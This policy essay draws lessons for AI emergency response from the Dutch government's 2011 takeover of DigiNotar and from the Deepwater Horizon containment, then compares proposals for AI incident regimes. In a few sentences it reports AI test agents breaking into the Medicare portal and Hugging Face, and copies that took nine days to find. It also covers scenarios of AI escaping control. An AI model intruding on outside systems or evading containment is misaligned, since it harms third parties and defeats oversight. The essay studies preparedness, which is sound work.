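In September 2011 the Dutch government took over the systems of DigiNotar, a company much smaller than Microsoft, in the middle of an incident. This went further than the American response in 2023, when agencies left Microsoft to repair its own cloud service. The Dutch response involved a core of ministries, an outside technical investigator and a new advisory board with private members, so it is close to a trial of a core group and an advisory council.

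The fullest account is an evaluation by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*. The inspectorate judged the response effective, but it belonged to one of the two ministries that led the response, and all ten people it interviewed were government officials.

### What DigiNotar sold

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that vouches for identities on the internet. When someone opens a bank's website, the site presents a digital certificate, and the browser checks that a trusted authority issued it. If so, the browser shows a padlock and encrypts the connection. Computers also use certificates to identify one another when they exchange data automatically. An attacker who obtains a false certificate for a website and diverts its visitors can pose as the site and read what they send.

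DigiNotar issued some certificates under its own brand and others under PKIoverheid, a government scheme with stricter rules and a compulsory annual audit. The state had other suppliers, but it used DigiNotar's certificates for its dealings with tax advisers and for DigiD, the login citizens use for public services. Lawyers alone had about 13,000 DigiNotar certificates.

### How the state found out

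Most of these dates come from *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2011), a letter two ministers sent to parliament.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | DigiNotar detects a break-in |
| 10 July | The hacker creates a false certificate for google.com |
| 27 July | DigiNotar finishes an internal inquiry, and someone is using the false certificate by this date |
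| 27 August | A Gmail user in Iran reports a browser warning on a Google forum |
| 29 August | The German government's computer emergency team alerts its Dutch counterpart, Govcert |
| 30 August | DigiNotar tells Govcert that the break-in affected only its own-brand certificates, and hires the security firm Fox-IT |
| 2 September | Fox-IT says it cannot rule out that the hacker also compromised government certificates |
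| 3 September | The interior minister withdraws the state's trust in DigiNotar at about 1 am, and the state takes over at 10 am |

DigiNotar never told the government about the break-in. The government learned of it 71 days after the company did, and only because Google's browser had rejected a certificate in Iran, where most of the known victims were. PKI Solutions' *Emphasizing Security Best Practices; the Rise and Fall of Diginotar* cites a magazine's figures of 531 false certificates and some 300,000 compromised Gmail accounts. The Dutch cabinet had no indication that anyone had used false certificates against people in the Netherlands.

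A certificate authority's business depends on trust, so DigiNotar may have feared that disclosure would ruin it. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* records that the company went bankrupt after the attack became public. A limited-use protection would not have removed that fear, because the danger came from customers and browser makers. The cabinet responded by promising a law that would require companies to report such events.

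### An investigator with two clients

For four days the government depended on DigiNotar and its contractor, Fox-IT. Govcert held several conference calls with DigiNotar, learned nothing new and waited for Fox-IT. The telecoms regulator, OPTA, had more leverage. On 31 August it used its legal powers to demand a draft of Fox-IT's report and the latest audit by the accounting firm PwC, according to ACM's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*. The investigators at OpenAI in 2026 had no such regulator to support them.

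Computable (2011) reported that Fox-IT found outdated software, easily cracked passwords and inadequate virus protection. The annual audits had evidently not led DigiNotar to fix these basic faults, which is a warning for governments that plan to rely on auditors of AI developers.

Fox-IT wrote its *Interim Report* so that the government and others could assess their own risks, though it left out some details for privacy and security. By the time of the final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the Interior Ministry had become Fox-IT's client. This change let the state keep investigators who already knew the systems. But Fox-IT also monitored the network after the takeover, so it was less independent in judging that period.

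### The takeover

When Fox-IT's news arrived on the afternoon of 2 September, officials were already discussing a worst-case plan to take over DigiNotar's certificate systems and move its customers to other suppliers. They feared that browser makers would otherwise reject every Dutch government certificate, whichever company had issued it. They hoped that publicly abandoning DigiNotar would preserve trust in the rest of the government's certificate scheme.

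Senior officials from several ministries met at 8 pm, and a committee of ministers met an hour later. The government then called the board of DigiNotar's American parent, VASCO Data Security International, which agreed to let the state run the business. The takeover came about 20 hours after Fox-IT's briefing.

The legal basis was therefore consent. On Saturday morning the state's lawyer was still arranging a power of attorney, which lets one party act for another. Hoogstraaten and colleagues record that an operational director acted for the state under it from that day. VASCO had reasons to cooperate because its subsidiary had lost the trust its business depended on. It issued a press release inviting the government to send people to work with it, according to *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* (2011). The case does not show what the cabinet could have done if VASCO had refused.

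The state needed little of DigiNotar's knowledge because it did not intend to keep the company going. It had to revoke certificates, keep the records in order, watch for misuse and issue a few new certificates if necessary. Fox-IT's specialists could help with this, and none of this work required knowing exactly how the hacker had got in.

The government found it harder to work out who would be affected when the certificates stopped working. The state audit service's report, *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, found that the number and type of government certificates in use had been unclear. The departments' chief information officers had to go through DigiNotar's customer list and ask each sector what would fail. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* examined how public bodies protected their digital communication with citizens. According to Computable's summary, it found that executives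 were too remote from digital security to direct it properly.

Four officials ran the response from day to day: the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security, the director of National Security, the head of the National Crisis Centre, and the Interior Ministry's director-general for central government operations. Their group, the Operational Team, was not part of any crisis plan. It prepared decisions for the ministers and let each organisation choose its own new supplier, because central allocation would have created a huge bureaucracy. When the hacker claimed to have broken into four more certificate authorities, the team split in two so the hunt for him would not distract the people keeping services running.

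Many organisations still struggled. The government and the municipalities' association formed seven "flying brigades" of specialists to help local councils, but about 29 per cent of the smaller municipalities were not ready on 12 September.

### Microsoft's update

After the Dutch state took over DigiNotar, browser makers still controlled whether its certificates worked, because they decide which authorities their software trusts. Google and others had already begun rejecting the certificates, and Microsoft planned an automatic Windows update for Tuesday 6 September that would block them all. Officials feared that the update would interrupt payments, court business and police systems before organisations had replaced their certificates.

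The government could only ask Microsoft to wait. Microsoft worried about falling behind competitors that had already acted, but on Monday morning it agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands for a week. It then refused to issue a joint press release because it did not want to appear to let a government direct its security decisions. The automatic update followed on 13 September and caused few problems. Some organisations, including the tax authority, blocked it manually to gain more time.

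The delay left Dutch users who did not install the update without its protection against false certificates for another week. Officials recognised that they would lose the public's trust if they called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, but that calling them unsafe might itself cause the disruption.

### The ICT Response Board

The ICT Response Board consists of computer experts from essential sectors, such as telecoms, energy, finance and drinking water, and from the government agencies concerned. According to the *Nationaal Crisisplan ICT* (2012), it analyses a large disruption and, if necessary, recommends measures. The Ministry of Economic Affairs provides the chair. The Dutch NCSC, the national cybersecurity centre that took over Govcert's work in 2012, convenes and supports the board.

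In a cyber crisis, only experts from the affected sector join the agencies on the board, which keeps it far smaller than the American sector councils. The centre stays in contact with the members between crises so that it can call on them quickly.

Formally, the board advises the essential sectors and the Advisory Team, a group of crisis advisers from the ministries. That team briefs the senior officials' committee, which advises the ministers.

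The board was new when the DigiNotar crisis began. A letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, had scheduled its first working version for 1 July 2011, and the government did not formally adopt the crisis plan behind it until December. Govcert convened the board at 10.30 am on 2 September, three and a half hours before Fox-IT's briefing, to find out what would happen if the government certificates proved unreliable. This was a good use of the board, because its members could work out the consequences while Fox-IT was still establishing the facts.

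The official route for the board's advice worked badly. Members of the Advisory Team did not understand certificates well enough to develop scenarios, so the team mainly passed information between the crisis organisation and the ministries. The Operational Team and the chief information officers took over its advisory work. The inspectorate says that the board advised as planned and that the Operational Team later drew on its advice, but it does not identify a decision that the board changed. The case is therefore better evidence that a government can convene such a board quickly than that the board improves decisions. It also suggests that experts should report directly to the people running the response.

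A second body, the Cyber Security Council, advised on strategy. Its members held a conference call on 6 September, generally approved of the response and recommended preparing for the problem to spread abroad. Their approval was not independent, because one of the council's two chairs, the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security, also sat on the Operational Team.

The board appears to still exist, though its current role is less certain. NIPV's *Bestuurlijke netwerkkaart 20 cybersecurity*, an undated guide from the Dutch public safety institute, still lists it. The government replaced the 2012 plan in 2020, calling it outdated, and a further plan followed in December 2022. The English edition, NCTV's *Nationwide Crisis Response Plan for Digital Crises* (2023), lets the National Coordinator bring in private partners depending on the type of crisis. It also acknowledges a shortage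 of specialists. The government tests these arrangements in a regular exercise called ISIDOOR. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, 120 organisations and more than 3,000 people took part in the 2023 edition.

### What carries over to an AI developer

The Dutch government acted once Fox-IT could not rule out a serious compromise, rather than waiting for proof. Governments may need to do the same in an AI incident, because the cause of a model's behaviour can take months to establish. But the cabinet could act on suspicion partly because other companies sold equivalent certificates. AI models are less interchangeable. A hospital that switches models has to test the new one on its own work, and another developer may lack the computing capacity to take on thousands of customers at once.

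Taking over a frontier developer would also be much harder. DigiNotar was small and operated in the Netherlands, though its parent was American. A frontier developer would have far more to lose by handing over control, and most governments would be dealing with a company whose staff and computers are abroad, as Australia was after the Medicare breach. Even with the company's consent, a state-appointed director would depend on its engineers to halt a model. A more realistic option would be a narrower power of attorney, agreed beforehand and limited to stopping specified runs and preserving their records.

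Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar's certificates without its help. The developer of a closed AI model usually controls access to it, although a cloud company that hosts the model may be able to stop running it. A government should therefore know in advance which companies could stop a model and whom to call at each.

The Dutch government could find out which public services the update would break, which gave it something to offer Microsoft in their talks. Officials had to compile much of the information about these services over a weekend in 2011. Governments can prepare for a similar conversation with an AI developer by keeping a list of which public services use each model and what those services would do without it.

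## Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo oil well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The rig sank two days later, and oil escaped from the sea floor, 5,000 feet down, for 87 days. The American government left BP, the well's operator, to stop the leak, but kept the power to approve or forbid each step. The Dutch government, by contrast, took over DigiNotar's operations a year later. American officials knew about the blowout from the first night, but they depended on BP to explain the state of the well and to plug it.

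The most detailed account of that work is *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Oil Spill Commission, an independent body that President Obama created in May 2010. The staff interviewed BP executives, who are named, and government officials and scientists, nearly all of whom are anonymous.

### Who was in command

The company behind a spill, called the responsible party, pays for the response and does much of the work. A Coast Guard admiral led the Unified Command as Federal On-Scene Coordinator. Federal agencies, the Gulf states and BP worked together in this command. After declaring a "spill of national significance" on 29 April, the government also appointed a National Incident Commander, Admiral Thad Allen. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, this was the first spill to receive that status and the first to have such a commander.

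The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, was the agency that was supposed to understand deepwater wells. BP wrote a detailed procedure for each operation at the well. MMS and Coast Guard officials at BP's offices in Houston helped find the hazards in each procedure, approved it and sent it to the Unified Command in Louisiana. There the MMS regional director or his deputy reviewed it again, and the coordinator gave the final approval. The government could reject a procedure at any of these three stages, but it had little basis for deciding when to do so.

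MMS never had more than four or five people in Houston. One of them worked over 80 hours a week and still missed more than half of the engineering meetings he was meant to attend. The MMS staff checked that procedures were safe and complied with regulations, but didn't ask whether they were likely to work or whether BP should try something else. One employee thought the industry had ten times the agency's expertise. When senior officials asked two others what they would do if the government took charge, both said they would hire a major oil company.

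The chain of command was also blurred in practice. BP employees sometimes supervised Coast Guard and other federal responders, according to commission text on BP's role archived by the drilling contractors' association IADC.

In early May BP tried to lower a 98-ton steel dome over the larger of two leaks and pipe the oil to a ship. Gas from a well can freeze with seawater into a slush called hydrates. BP had a plan to keep the dome clear of hydrates once it was in place, but they formed while crews were still positioning it, blocked the opening and made the dome float upwards. BP had told the Interior Department that the chance of success was "Medium/High". Experts elsewhere in the industry told the Commission's staff that the dome had been widely expected to fail because of hydrates. No government official had examined BP's plan for the hydrates or its forecast of success.

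### How the government gained expertise

| Date in 2010 | Who arrived or what changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| From 21 April | MMS staff work in the companies' Houston operations centres | They observe, and later approve procedures |
| Early May | Engineers from three national laboratories | They help BP to obtain images and measurements |
| 7 May | Marcia McNutt, director of the US Geological Survey | She stays in Houston to oversee work on the well |
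| 12 May | Energy Secretary Steven Chu and his science advisers | They meet BP and start to learn about the well |
| 28–29 May | Officials insist on joining BP's closed meetings | The government begins to question BP's strategy |
| Mid to late June | Engineers from competing oil companies | The government consults them more often, sometimes without BP |
| 19 June | The coordinator writes to BP | BP must submit every containment decision for review |
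| 8 July | Allen writes to BP | Key steps now need his personal approval |

Chu had won a Nobel Prize in physics. His deputy, Tom Hunter, ran Sandia National Laboratories and had spent most of his career on nuclear weapons. One adviser, Richard Garwin, had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and later helped put out oil fires in Kuwait. Another, George Cooper, had headed a university petroleum engineering programme, but others had no background in oil. The team needed most of May to learn enough about deepwater wells to take part in decisions, and BP set the strategy in the meantime.

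The newly arrived scientists and engineers had no formal place in the command structure. MMS and the Coast Guard worked on the third floor of BP's building, and the laboratories' engineers worked on the eighteenth. An MMS employee who was there from April to July never dealt with the laboratory team and did not know what it was doing. BP answered questions but volunteered little, so officials had to know what to ask for. The scientists did not set up a process for sending BP formal requests until mid-June.

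The turning point came on the night of 28 May, when BP's engineers met privately to work out why their latest attempt to plug the well had failed. The MMS regional director, Lars Herbst, and a Coast Guard admiral, Kevin Cook, walked into one of the meetings and said they had a right to be there. This surprised BP's staff, because officials had apparently never insisted on it before. From then on, laboratory and Geological Survey scientists analysed BP's plans, and Chu's advisers made the company consider what could go wrong. The government had held the authority to do this for weeks, but began to use it only once it had people who could understand BP's answers.

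### Competitors as advisers

BP asked its competitors for help from the start. By early May it had brought Exxon, Shell and ConocoPhillips together with university engineers and the specialist firms that control damaged wells. In June the government began consulting the competitors directly, often in conference calls with 30 or more people.

The calls were badly run. According to one industry participant, they had no agenda, people talked over one another, and he once found that he had been speaking to Chu without realising it. He rarely saw data that wasn't already public. BP thought its competitors had a conflict of interest, and some officials agreed and discounted their advice. The companies worried about legal liability and may have held back.

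Liability could also have made companies too cautious. On 28 July an executive whose company owned one of BP's contractors wrote to oppose a plan to pump heavy mud into the capped well. BP's vice-president of engineering, Paul Tooms, claimed that the executive had privately admitted writing only to protect his company in case the operation went wrong. The Commission's staff could not confirm this. The government approved the plan with a pressure limit, and the operation worked.

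Officials still found the industry's input helpful, and in July that input changed the timing of the most important test of the response. Both sides told the staff that the government could have made better use of the competitors by settling access and liability in advance. An advisory council that included AI developers would need the same preparation.

### Why the official flow rate stayed too low

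Engineers need to know the oil's pressure to plug a well. The National Oil Spill Commission's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, another draft staff paper, traces how the official estimate of the flow rate rose more than tenfold.

| Announced in 2010 | Barrels a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently BP, without supporting documents |
| 28 April | 5,000 | A government scientist's rough calculation |
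| 27 May | 12,000–25,000 | Minimum figures from a new Flow Rate Technical Group |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | Pooled estimates from the group's video experts |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | The group's work, with pressure readings from Chu's team |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings from the cap, and a model of the reservoir |

The estimate of 5,000 barrels a day came from an unsolicited one-page note by a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), who wanted to warn his colleagues that 1,000 was far too low. He assumed that the broken pipe had an opening 40 centimetres across, that fluid left it at 15 centimetres a second, and that half of the fluid was oil. An opening that size has an area of about 0.126 square metres, so about 1,630 cubic metres of fluid would flow out each day. Half of that would be oil, or roughly 5,100 barrels.

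But the scientist thought the speed could be anything from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, which gives about 2,400 to more than 10,000 barrels a day. He also left out the second leak. Researchers from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who measured both leaks on 31 May, later estimated that the second leak alone released 18,500 barrels a day. The scientist had called his figure very rough, yet it remained the government's only official estimate for a month.

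One reason was that few people could check the estimate. BP controlled the underwater cameras and released its first video of the main leak, 30 seconds long, on 12 May. Within a day, three scientists at different universities had used the video to make their own estimates. If half of the fluid was oil, these came to 10,000–50,000, 25,000–50,000 and about 36,000 barrels a day. One of the scientists, Steven Wereley, measured how fast billows in the plume moved across the screen, a method he had co-written a book about. After BP released a video of the second leak, he raised his total to about 50,000 barrels a day.

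BP replied that nobody could estimate the flow accurately. It had asked Woods Hole on 1 May to examine the well's failed valves, which would have included measuring the flow, but it cancelled the job to concentrate on the dome. A measurement close to the final figure might otherwise have been available weeks earlier.

Officials also believed the flow estimate made little difference. They said they had planned the clean-up for the worst case, which BP put at 60,000 barrels a day by early May. That may well have been true for the ships and crews collecting oil at the surface. But the public heard only the low estimate and an assurance that the response did not depend on it. The Commission's staff learned that NOAA had asked the White House budget office for permission to publish its worst-case models and been refused.

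The expert group's first published estimates were also too low. In May, some members of its video team had produced upper estimates above 50,000 barrels a day, but the group published only their minimum figures because it considered the upper ones unreliable. The government later calculated that the well released 4.9 million barrels in total, which BP called 20 to 50 per cent too high. *A method for the production of large volumes of WAF and CEWAF*, a marine science paper, gives a later figure of 3.19 million barrels for the oil that entered the water, down from an earlier 4.1 million. Even 3.19 million barrels over 87 days is an average of more than 36,000 a day.

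### What the wrong figure did to the repairs

The error also affected work at the well. BP predicted that the dome would collect about 85 per cent of the oil, but the ship waiting above could process only 15,000 barrels a day, a quarter of the actual flow. The larger-than-estimated flow probably also made the hydrates form sooner. A better estimate might not have changed BP's decision to try the dome, since BP had no other collection ship available and few other options ready.

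The "top kill" of 26 to 28 May was a more serious case. BP pumped heavy drilling mud into the top of the well to try to force the oil back down. Its modelling suggested that this was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were coming up. The national laboratories had used the official estimate of 5,000 in their own model. On the day the operation began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was 13,000, and the official replied that a new estimate, due shortly, would start at 12,000 to 25,000. They still went ahead. BP's three attempts all failed, although it pumped at up to 80 barrels a minute and added rubber and other debris to the mud in the last two.

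BP then misdiagnosed the failure. The well's casing contained disks designed to burst under pressure, and BP concluded that they had probably collapsed and let the mud escape into the surrounding rock. If so, closing the well at the top could force oil out through the same holes and up through the sea floor, where nobody could contain it. The laboratories doubted that much mud had escaped through the disks, but they accepted that the disks might have failed. BP and the government therefore gave up on sealing the well and concentrated on collecting the oil.

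Several government scientists later thought the oil had simply been flowing fast enough to throw the mud back out. Bud's Offshore Energy's *Macondo still matters to be resolved* (2021), an industry blog post, also attributes the failure to too little pressure from the mud, and counts the decision to stop on 28 May among the questions investigators never settled. BP did not seal the well until 15 July, 48 days after the last attempt. It is unclear how much of that time an accurate flow rate would have saved, because the equipment and the safety studies also took weeks.

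In an AI incident, the comparable figures are the number of systems that agents have entered and the number of copies still running. In July 2026, OpenAI needed nine days to find its last running copy. An authority that plans around a developer's first count could make the same mistake as the engineers at Macondo, and then misunderstand why its measures failed.

### The July test

By July BP had built a capping stack, a set of valves that could seal the top of the well. The laboratories helped confirm that the damaged equipment below could bear the stack's weight. The government also pressed BP to fit two pressure sensors accurate to 2 pounds per square inch (psi), compared with 400 psi for the only sensor on the original equipment.

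Before anyone closed the valves, government scientists studied what would happen if the disks had collapsed. They calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before oil reached the sea floor. BP first preferred a more optimistic estimate but later accepted theirs. The government then allowed for a leak of only 20,000 barrels and set rules for a test. If the pressure stayed below 6,000 psi, the well was probably badly damaged and BP had to reopen it within six hours. If the pressure was between 6,000 and 7,500 psi, there might be either a leak or a depleted reservoir, and the test could run for 24 hours. Above 7,500 psi, it could run for 48 hours.

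Allen authorised the test on 12 July. The next day, about two hours before it was due to start, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen delayed the test for a day while scientists consulted other experts, who thought the risks were manageable. After another day's delay to repair a small leak in the stack, BP closed the valves on the afternoon of 15 July, which stopped the flow of oil.

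The first pressure readings were just above 6,600 psi, in the uncertain range, and rising slowly. One government scientist calculated from them that the well was leaking about 3,500 barrels a day. Garwin, who had opposed the test from the beginning, wanted to end it immediately. After an hour and a half the advisers agreed that oil was leaking into the rock and that the Coast Guard should order BP to reopen the well. BP heard of this and telephoned Herbst, who looked at the data and thought the well should stay closed overnight.

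Cook's argument prevailed. BP and the government had foreseen a reading like this one and had agreed to allow 24 hours for it. There was also time to wait, because a leak of 3,500 barrels a day would have taken almost six days to reach the agreed limit of 20,000 barrels.

That evening a Geological Survey scientist in Houston photographed the pressure graph with his phone and sent it to a colleague in California, Paul Hsieh. BP had warned staff not to share the results unless strictly necessary, because the results could affect its share price. Hsieh worked through the night on a model of the reservoir. He assumed a flow of 55,000 barrels a day since April and found that the reservoir had lost enough oil to explain the low pressure without a significant leak. If he had used the old figure of 5,000, he would have calculated far less depletion, and a leak would have looked more likely.

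In the morning, both BP and Hsieh argued for keeping the well closed. Participants disagree about whose presentation had more influence, but the government kept the valves shut and reviewed the decision every six hours. The well held, and BP filled it with mud and cement in August. Allen declared it dead on 19 September.

### Whether the scientists helped

A senior official described BP's attitude before the scientists intervened as "hope for the best, plan for the best, expect the best". The scientists made the company plan for failure. Government teams largely provided the better sensors and the rules for the test. On 12 May, Garwin suggested collecting oil through two side pipes on the well's valves, and from mid-June a ship connected to one of them burned as much as 10,000 barrels a day.

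Tooms complained that theoretical scientists think about risk differently from engineers, and that they slowed the work. BP's well had just blown out, which weakens his claim that the company knew how to manage risk. But some of the government's own engineers in Houston made a similar complaint. The advisers, most of whom joined by telephone, sent them ideas that took much effort to disprove and strained their relations with BP. The government also appears to have delayed installing the capping stack for a few days to study the risks, and each extra day let tens of thousands of barrels of oil into the Gulf.

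The engineers' favourite example was a pressure gauge that the advisers wanted in the loose cap BP used to collect oil in June. The first gauge failed, and the second occupied an underwater vehicle for days. The second gauge's reading hardly changed when lightning stopped the collection of oil, although the pressure should have jumped, so the gauge had probably frozen. Yet according to the Commission's other staff paper, the first accurate official estimate of the flow came from readings of a gauge in the same cap, apparently this one. Either the gauge worked for a while before it failed, or the advisers reached roughly the right estimate partly by luck.

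During the July test, on the evening of the 15th, the advisers were ready to reopen a sound well, and BP was right to object. But BP's confidence alone had been a poor guide in May. A rule that both sides had accepted before they knew the result, and a new analysis by someone who did not work for BP, protected the July decision. The record supports giving outside scientists the power to demand evidence and set conditions, but offers much weaker support for letting them design repairs from a distance.

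When the Commission published its final recommendations in January 2011, co-chairman Bob Graham said regulators had been "consistently outmatched" (KUNC, *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched*, 2011). The Commission wanted a more independent offshore safety office with enough money to attract good engineers. It also wanted companies' plans to assess realistically whether they could contain a blowout, and the government to review those plans rigorously (IADC, *Oil Spill Response and Containment*). Commission staff added that smaller companies might need insurance or a shared response organisation, because even BP, with almost unlimited money, had taken 87 days to contain the blowout.

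### Limits of the comparison

The oil came from a fixed, known location and one cap could stop all of it, whereas AI agents can move between networks and a stolen model can run in many places at once. The spill was also visible from space, so scientists could show that the official estimate of the flow rate was wrong without needing BP's permission. Outsiders have no comparable way to observe a developer's training run.

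Scientists understood the physics of oil reservoirs well, but not this particular reservoir. Hsieh could test his model against a pressure reading, and the two sides could agree on what 6,000 psi would mean. No comparable measurement shows whether a retrained AI model is safe to restart, so a government and a developer would find it harder to set such clear rules in advance.

BP and the government both badly wanted the leak to stop and mainly disagreed about how. A developer, by contrast, may have reasons to keep running a model that the government wants withdrawn. Officials at Macondo also had time to learn. They took 38 days to begin overseeing BP's strategy in earnest, while OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and were expelled within three days.

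## Proposals for a standing core group and council

During the Macondo oil spill, the US government spent weeks finding scientists and working out how to challenge BP. Researchers, an advisory committee and OpenAI have proposed ways to make such arrangements before an AI emergency. Most of the proposals are American, and they cover which agency should be in charge in more detail than who should advise it.

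### The main designs

The *Recommendations* (2023) of NAIAC, the committee that advised the President on AI, proposed a rapid response team to catalogue incidents, test models and coordinate responses. The Commerce Department would sponsor the team with other agencies, and a federally funded research centre would host it. Companies may be more willing to share trade secrets with these centres because they work for the government but sit outside it. The committee modelled the team on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency set up inside such a centre in the 1980s and which had basic capabilities within several months. The committee did not ask for power to compel developers to cooperate.

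In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined three emergencies: an AI system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and biological weapons made with the help of a public model. They found that a developer might not have to pass on a warning, that a junior official who received one might not know whom to tell, and that senior officials might have no plan to follow. They proposed a preparedness office, hotlines with trained staff, regular interviews with developers' employees, and inspectors based inside the companies. The office would write and rehearse response plans, which would include phone numbers for developers and computing providers.

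Little of what was proposed existed in permanent form by late 2026. The nearest equivalents were a temporary federal task force and the developers' voluntary pledges to host evaluators. In 2024 a presidential order still required developers to report some safety tests, but by autumn 2026 they had no comparable federal duty. According to The Future Society's *AI security policy*, no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

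*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed stronger legal powers. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that later weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency would coordinate containment if necessary. Afterwards the agency could examine the model and its records, and order all relevant developers to strengthen their defences. Ortega based these powers on American rules for nuclear plants, aviation and dangerous biological research, but did not say which agency should hold them or how it would acquire the necessary skills.

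*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended building on CAISI instead. CAISI would lead on AI risks across the government. The White House science office and the National Security Council would run a working group on AI and national security. CNAS also wanted contingency plans, regular exercises with companies and non-profits, and a way to review incidents afterwards.

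OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. It would strengthen CAISI, which would evaluate the most capable models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the blueprint and critiques each provision. Khan's main objection is that much of the plan depends on definitions, measurements and qualified assessors that do not yet exist.

China's emergency law divides a response into four phases, from prevention to reconstruction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests AI measures for each phase, including direct channels between developers and officials, outside experts vetted in advance, and reviews to find failures without assigning blame. The paper concentrates on prevention, which it compares to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes.

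| Design | Who leads | Who advises | What triggers action | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIAC | Commerce, with other agencies | Industry and universities | Threats unique to AI | Coordination |
| Wasil and colleagues | A new preparedness office | AI and security experts | Red lines set in advance | Halting development |
| Ortega | An unnamed agency | Not specified | An event that weakens a safety claim | Access to the model, compulsory security changes |
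| CNAS | CAISI and a White House working group | Companies and non-profits, through exercises | Scenarios in contingency plans | Compulsory testing, if voluntary sharing fails |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Certified private assessors | A "critical safety incident" | Compulsory evaluation before release |
| Zhang and colleagues | Developers and existing regulators | Vetted outside experts | Dangerous capabilities | Suspending access to a model |

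### What should set off a response

A reporting trigger based on safety claims catches near misses that one based on harm would not. In Ortega's example, an American nuclear plant had to report in 2024 that it had gone eight hours without a working secondary containment, although no meltdown was expected. Similarly, a developer that had claimed its safeguards were robust would have to report that someone had bypassed them, even if nobody was hurt.

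Ortega acknowledges that developers could avoid having to report incidents by claiming as little as possible. To counter this, the agency could review each case before release and insist on some broad claims. A larger gap is that the proposal covers only publicly released models. The agents that broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face were running in internal tests, so neither incident would have been reportable. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. If OpenAI had been required to claim that its test agents could not enter outsiders' systems, it would have had to report both break-ins as soon as it discovered them.

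OpenAI's blueprint has the same gap, since its reporting duty covers incidents involving deployed models. It also doesn't define "critical safety incident". Khan points out that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022 and that the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

Officials also need to know when a reported incident becomes an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for this in developers' published safety frameworks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials without agreed triggers debated what they were facing instead of responding to it. RAND Europe ran these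 exercises for German, Dutch and French officials, with 15 to 20 of them playing cabinet members in each. Participants in earlier RAND exercises wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis, along with rapid AI and cyber analysis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

A low threshold produces false alarms. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, warn that companies afraid of liability may report too much and overwhelm the officials who read the reports. A government can reduce this problem with a low threshold for phoning a duty officer and a higher one for convening the core group. The higher threshold should be a short list of facts that an officer can check at night, such as whether an agent has altered data at an essential service.

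### Which agency should lead

CNAS wants CAISI, the testing centre, to be the government's home for technical AI expertise, and developers already know the centre. But testing models is quite different from running an emergency response. More money would help with staffing, and according to Khan, a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its reported budget.

In a blog post, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for the Department of Homeland Security because an emergency that begins with AI may spread between sectors, and the department already works with the agencies responsible for each. CSET adds that the department and its partners would need more AI expertise.

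An intelligence chief leads the current American task force, but intelligence agencies are poorly placed to warn thousands of hospitals. O'Brien and colleagues instead propose that one office receive reports and pass them to working groups of agencies, each with its own lead. This arrangement suits a wide range of risks, but if an incident involved several groups, nobody might be in charge of the whole response.

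A cyber or emergency agency seems a better lead than a testing centre, which would be a permanent member of the core group. Even in the middle of the night, the agency can get a model tester on the phone within minutes, but a testing centre cannot set up a 24-hour operations room and a list of hospital contacts that quickly.

The head of the testing centre should be able to take an objection straight to the minister, so that the lead agency does not repeat the failures of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated US offshore drilling at the time of the Macondo blowout. A separate body should investigate incidents afterwards, as in American aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules.

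### Access to models and seats on the council

CNAS would start with voluntary information-sharing and prepare a plan to make it compulsory, while Ortega would make access compulsory from the start. In Ortega's worked example, a criminal uses a model to prepare fraudulent emails to an electricity company's staff. The developer reports this after six hours, and the agency warns the company. Twenty days after the report, the agency obtains the full record of the criminal's requests and learns how they got past the safeguards.

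A government could rely on agreements for routine testing and keep a legal power to demand records for incidents. It would need some of those records within hours, much sooner than in Ortega's example.

OpenAI's blueprint proposes that CAISI develop its evaluation methods with developers. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their knowledge, but warns that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime. Khan proposes that the public body write and publish the final methods. Khan adds that the government might assess developers itself instead of certifying private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

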